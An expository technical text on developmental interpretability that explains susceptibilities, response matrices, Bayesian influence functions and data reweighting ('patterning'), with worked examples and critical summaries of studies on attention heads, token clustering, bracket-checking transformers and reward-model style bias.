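Two attention heads can have the same refined LLC even if one completes repeated names and the other closes brackets. To learn what a head does, one has to know which data its weights matter for. Data refinement shows this for one dataset at a time, with a new sampling run for each. Derivatives of the free energy can show it for many datasets, or even single words, from the same samples.

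The estimator of λ uses the derivative of the free energy with respect to β, which is an average loss. The other derivatives come from changing the training data instead of β.

### How an average responds to new data

Let O(w) be any quantity that one can compute from the weights, such as the loss on a test set. Physicists call this an observable. Suppose that a small fraction h of the data now comes from a different distribution. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new distribution minus the loss on the old one, the population loss becomes L(w) + h·ΔL(w). Adding a term s·O(w) to the exponent of the local posterior gives the free energy

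F(h, s) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·[L(w) + h·ΔL(w)] − s·O(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²) dw

The slope of the free energy with respect to s, at s = 0, is the average of O over the local posterior. The derivative of this slope with respect to h is the rate at which the average changes as the data shift. To calculate this rate, we write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the local posterior before the shift.

1. The shift multiplies the density at each w by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)), apart from a constant that makes the total one.
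2. For small h, this factor is close to 1 − nβ·h·ΔL(w).
3. The new average of O is therefore ⟨O·(1 − nβ·h·ΔL)⟩ / ⟨1 − nβ·h·ΔL⟩.
4. To first order in h, this equals ⟨O⟩ − nβ·h·(⟨O·ΔL⟩ − ⟨O⟩·⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in the last pair of round brackets is the covariance of O and ΔL. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide the rate of change by nβ and call the result a susceptibility:

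χ = −Cov(O, ΔL)

Physicists also use "susceptibility" for the response of a material's magnetization to a magnetic field. The covariance involves only the original local posterior, so one can sample with SGLD on the original data, record the losses on other datasets while sampling, and predict the response to each dataset without retraining. The susceptibility to a dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its individual examples. For a language model, this gives a separate value for every token in its context.

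The derivation doesn't require large n or a singular model, but it applies only to small shifts in the data and to the posterior around one trained network. Experiments would have to test whether a network retrained on the shifted data changes in the same way.

### Two heads and two kinds of text

Suppose head A has a single weight a, head B has a single weight b, and training has set both to zero. Half the text consists of repeated phrases, on which the excess loss is 4a² + b². The other half consists of brackets, on which the excess loss is a² + 4b². Head A therefore matters more for phrases and head B for brackets, but the excess loss on the whole text is 2.5a² + 2.5b², which is equally sensitive to both weights.

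With nβ = 100 and a negligible localization term, a and b are independent Gaussian variables with variance 0.002. The observable is 2.5a² for head A and 2.5b² for head B. Each averages 0.005, so the refined estimate for each head is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

For a shift towards phrases, ΔL = 1.5a² − 1.5b². The variance of a² is 2 × 0.002² = 0.000008, so the susceptibility of head A is −2.5 × 1.5 × 0.000008 = −0.00003. The other three values are calculated in the same way.

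| | Shift towards phrases | Shift towards brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.00003 | +0.00003 |
| Head B | +0.00003 | −0.00003 |

This is a response matrix, and it distinguishes the two heads, which λ̂ could not. It also predicts that if a tenth of the data comes from additional phrases, the average for head A will change by 100 × 0.1 × (−0.00003) = −0.0003, from 0.0050 to 0.0047. The loss on the new mixture is 2.65a² + 2.35b², which gives an exact average of 0.00472.

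The susceptibility describes how the average of a fixed function, 2.5a², changes when the samples move, which is different from the rate of change of the learning coefficient. Both refined LLCs are 1/2 before and after the shift, because the loss is still quadratic in a and b. An estimate of the LLC on the new data would average 2.65a² instead of 2.5a², and this change in the function exactly cancels the effect of moving the samples. Baker and colleagues relate their susceptibilities to a rate of change of the refined LLC, but that relation requires the observable to change with the data. A response matrix can therefore be informative even if no learning coefficient changes.

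### Recovering known attention heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. Earlier ablations had identified the roles of many of its 16 heads, so the results could be checked against those findings. The observable for each head was the rise in loss when only that head's weights move. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen sources, including computer code, patents, emails and court decisions. Each row of the response matrix holds one token's susceptibilities, with one column per head.

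Once each head's average over all tokens is subtracted, a negative entry means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive entry means that such changes make the token more probable, so the head normally suppresses it. A token's sign can depend on its context. For head 0:0, "to" was usually positive in ordinary English and negative inside LaTeX commands.

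Principal component analysis, applied to each layer separately, gave three interpretable patterns. The first accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, and was almost the same for every head. It separated word endings from word beginnings and spaces. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its sign correctly separated the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that supply them from the other eleven heads. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. Random signs would divide the heads in one layer correctly about once in 128 tries. Baker and colleagues found the same result in all four models they trained from different random seeds.

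The third component is less convincing. Five heads had positive values, and ablation had linked three of them to matching brackets. A fourth, 1:4, seems to handle verb phrases and other paired expressions, but its role is unclear.

The way Baker and colleagues estimate susceptibilities may explain part of the dominant first component. One sampling chain moves only the head's weights, and another moves all the weights. With the subscripts "head" and "all" for averages over these chains, their estimate is equivalent to

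χ̂ = −Cov_head(O, ΔL) + ⟨O⟩_head · (⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨ΔL⟩_head)

The term ⟨ΔL⟩_all doesn't depend on the head. If moving all the weights affects the losses much more than moving one head's weights, this term gives every column nearly the same pattern. That pattern would contain some information about the network as a whole, but little about the individual head.

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation scores for individual tokens in two heads and two datasets, and found almost no correlation. They take this as evidence that the method adds information, but it also means that ablation confirms only the grouping of heads, not the values for individual tokens. A separate check compared the average susceptibility over tokens with a direct estimate for each dataset. The correlation was 0.96, and the slope was 9.8 where the derivation predicts 10. This shows that the calculation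 is consistent, although both estimates would share any error in the sampling.

Baker and colleagues consider sampling the main limitation because the effect of its settings is poorly understood. The method is also expensive, since every head requires its own sampling chain. Analyzing one checkpoint cost them about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

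### Grouping tokens by their responses

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, a network's heads should respond to them in similar ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise using the modes that Chen and Murfet defined, which link groups of contexts to groups of continuations. The network's responses to a token are a weighted sum of its responses to the modes, where each weight describes how strongly the mode connects the context with the token. Tokens that depend on the same strong mode should therefore produce similar responses, if the network has learned to respond to that mode.

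Gordon and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model from a family trained on the Pile. They calculated the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens from 13 sources. Before comparing tokens, they put all the components on the same scale and subtracted each token's average over components, which removes the pattern all components share. They then connected every token to its 45 nearest neighbours in a graph and looked for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

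The search starts from a random token and ranks other tokens by how often a random walk from that token visits them. It then groups the top-ranked tokens, choosing the cutoff that gives the lowest conductance, which is the share of the group's connections that lead out of it. If this group includes almost every token that the walk reached, the starting point was probably in the dense middle of the data, and the search discards that region. This procedure found 510 clusters.

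Many clusters separate different uses of one symbol. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are in different clusters from closing ones. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same function, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and people reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their examples.

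As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to represent another network's internal activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a feature as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), and nearly all the matching features were active in fewer than 5% of contexts from other clusters.

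The two methods measure different things, since one varies the weights and the other examines activations, so some agreement between them is encouraging. But the autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and provided about 98,000 candidate features across three layers. Many clusters also contain only one token, and a feature that detects that token could match without reflecting a shared computation. Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the match rate.

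They also tested the clusters in five larger Pythia models. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster were still closer together than random groups of tokens. Repeating the whole search on the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models should respond to more patterns. One possible cause is that sampling works less well in more dimensions.

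In the most relevant control, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, so the loss no longer affected which weights the sampler visited. This replaced the local posterior with Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

| | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

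With Gaussian noise, the components responded more alike. Clusters covered about 21% of the tokens instead of 64%, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The shape of the loss landscape therefore improved the results, but not all of them depended on it, since random noise still gave 288 clusters.

The settings limit how different the two sets of samples can be. With nβ = 3 and γ = 300, the loss constrains the samples at least as strongly as the Gaussian term only in directions with a curvature of 100 or more. In flatter directions, the local posterior is close to Gaussian noise. Removing the loss term also lets the samples move farther in the steepest directions, so the two sets differ in the size of the movements as well as their shape. A second control with smaller noise could separate these effects.

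### The influence of single training examples

The same covariance can describe how one training example affects another. Statisticians have long used influence functions for this, which estimate how the best parameter would move if one example counted slightly more. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian. In a singular model this inverse may not exist, and in practice researchers add a correction to make the calculation stable.

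Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a Bayesian version that avoids the inverse. If ℓ_i(w) and ℓ_j(w) are the losses on examples i and j, the influence of i on j is

−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

over the posterior. A negative influence means that giving i more weight lowers the loss on j, so i helps the model to learn j. This is the susceptibility to a single example with another example's loss as the observable, apart from constants that depend on the convention.

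The influence should change during a phase transition. Suppose that the posterior gives probability π to one region and 1 − π to another. The total covariance is then the average covariance within the regions plus

π·(1 − π)·(difference in average ℓ_i)·(difference in average ℓ_j)

where both differences compare the first region with the second. The factor π·(1 − π) is largest at π = 1/2, in the middle of the transition.

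For example, suppose the second region's loss is 0.8 lower on i and 0.4 higher on j, and the covariance within each region is 0.02. Far from the transition, the influence of i on j is −0.02, so i is helpful. Halfway through the transition, the additional covariance is −0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.08, so the influence becomes +0.06 and i is harmful.

Lee and colleagues looked for such changes in a two-layer linear network that learns which features belong to which objects. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example worsened the network's predictions for the sparrow. The influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

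Retraining without individual objects changed the losses over time in a way similar to the covariance estimates, and an exact calculation for the linear network also agreed with them. Removing an object only for short periods had the largest effect in the period when its estimated influence had peaked. These results are good evidence that the covariance measures a real effect of the data on training, at least in a network this simple.

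This result is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. In this network, the calculated influence depends on how strongly gradient training has learned each distinction, and that dependence already accounts for the peaks. A sampler that stays near one checkpoint would also miss the additional covariance if the two regions were far apart. Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes in influence for brackets and repeated sequences in language models, at about the time of known training stages. This agreement in timing is less direct evidence of cause than their retraining experiments.

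### Choosing data to change a network

If a response matrix predicts how a change in the data will alter a network, one can also ask which change in the data would produce a desired alteration. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as dμ = χ·dh, where dh lists the changes in the weight of each kind of data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages. They then calculate

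dh = χ†·dμ

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. If the target is achievable, this gives the smallest reweighting that reaches it to first order. In the example with two heads, lowering the average for A and raising it for B requires more phrases and fewer brackets. Lowering both averages is impossible, because the two rows of the matrix are exact opposites. A target can also be achievable but require very large changes, since a response that is a hundred times weaker needs a reweighting a hundred times stronger. Errors in the estimated response grow by the same factor.

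An experiment of this kind tests whether the sampled covariances are accurate enough, whether the linear prediction holds for large changes, and whether SGD responds to new data as the local posterior does. It doesn't test λ̂ unless the target involves a learning coefficient, because the covariance formula would be valid even if every estimate of λ were wrong.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. The second principal component had linked this circuit to repeated sequences, so they changed the weight of the corresponding tokens in the training loss. They trained four models at each of zero, one, two and four times the normal weight. At zero, induction heads hardly formed. At two and four, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to previous matches. Models trained at the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes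 two, while those trained at four times that weight often had three.

The intervention shows that the tokens identified by the susceptibilities drive the circuit's formation. Someone who already knew what induction heads do could have chosen similar tokens by searching for repetitions, but the response matrix revealed them without that search. By themselves, the changes in the heads don't show whether the rise in λ̂ during stage LM4 depends on the circuit.

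### Two algorithms for checking brackets

Wang and Murfet's second experiment did involve λ. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which method it learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

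Since both solutions fit the training data perfectly, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise λ more for one solution than for the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two useful types of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

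| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes had the intended effect. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both methods classify these strings identically, but including more of them greatly changed how the networks generalize.

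The estimates of λ matched the predictions in only one of the two cases. On the data with more "almost nested" strings, λ̂ rose considerably for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. More "almost equal" strings should have raised λ̂ for the networks that counted. Instead, λ̂ fell for both kinds, most of all for those that checked nesting. The difference between the coefficients still moved in favour of nesting, so the final result agrees with the free energy formula, but Wang and Murfet had not predicted that it would come about through a fall in λ̂.

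They suggest that the changes were too large for a linear approximation. Another possible cause is that a susceptibility differs from a change in the LLC. The susceptibilities hold the loss in the observable fixed, whereas Wang and Murfet calculated λ̂ with the loss on the new data. In the example with two heads, the part that the susceptibility omits cancelled the response completely, and in a real network it could outweigh the response.

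A simple explanation that doesn't involve λ also predicts both results in the table. An "almost nested" string has no error until the last two brackets, so these examples train a network to compare the totals precisely. An "almost equal" string often has an unmatched closing bracket early on, which a network that checks nesting can detect easily, so adding such strings rewards checking the order. One could test between the two explanations by retraining on strings for which the susceptibilities and this simple reasoning give different predictions.

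Wang and Murfet see their results as evidence that SGD tends to find solutions with higher posterior probability, but acknowledge that this remains a hypothesis. The experiment supports it in a case where both solutions were already common outcomes of training.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

The first practical application involves a much larger network. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to reflect human preferences. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, partly because people tend to prefer them. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time, and training can turn this modest tendency into a strong bias.

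In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the bias from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

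Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, which presents each response in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. The correct response has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the richer style on the Hard split. The observables were the losses on these splits, and the target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. They sampled around the trained reward model, calculated a weight for every training example, and trained again on the reweighted data. A second version of the target used fifteen losses, one for each difficulty in each of five subject areas.

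The table gives average accuracy in percent over five random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target with fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2), from below random guessing to somewhat above it. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, so the gap between the two splits shrank from 45 points to 17. The Normal split best measures how well a model judges content, because style gives no hint there. Accuracy on Normal changed by less than two points with either target, so the retrained models relied less on style but were hardly better at recognizing correct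 answers.

RM-Bench also supplied the losses that defined the target, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points when three losses defined the target and by 4.3 points when fifteen did. The fifteen-loss target improved the overall score on RM-Bench, but only by 1.7 points.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite SteerRM, a method that uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its best published gain on the Hard split is 13.2 points, and its main configuration gains 10.3 points. These gains are similar in size to theirs, but SteerRM's come from a different reward model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. A more informative baseline would use the same data and a simple rule, such as giving less weight to examples in which the longer response won.

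As a side effect of the first target, accuracy collapsed on prompts that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. Because every weight belongs to a particular training example, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the collapse to a small class of examples. They confirmed the diagnosis by ablating that class, then used it to design the target with fifteen losses. The ability to trace a failure to specific data is a practical advantage, regardless of why the method works.

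Weights calculated on the model with 9 billion parameters also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without new sampling. They worked partially for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a different architecture. Wang and colleagues infer that the weights capture something about the data. Reusing the weights reduces the computation the method needs, but their transfer to other models weakens the case that the improvement depends on the internal structure of one particular network.

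The observables in this experiment are ordinary benchmark losses, and the method needs only their covariances with the losses on training examples. Its success is evidence that such covariances can guide retraining at this scale. The experiment does not use the learning coefficient, so it does not test whether the estimate λ̂ is accurate.

A fixed benchmark also can't show how the reward model will behave in use, because a language model trained against the reward model produces different responses from those in the benchmark and may find biases that the benchmark doesn't measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing one bias can redirect training towards another feature that correlates with reward. Testing the patterned reward model properly would require training a language model against it and examining what that model learns to write.
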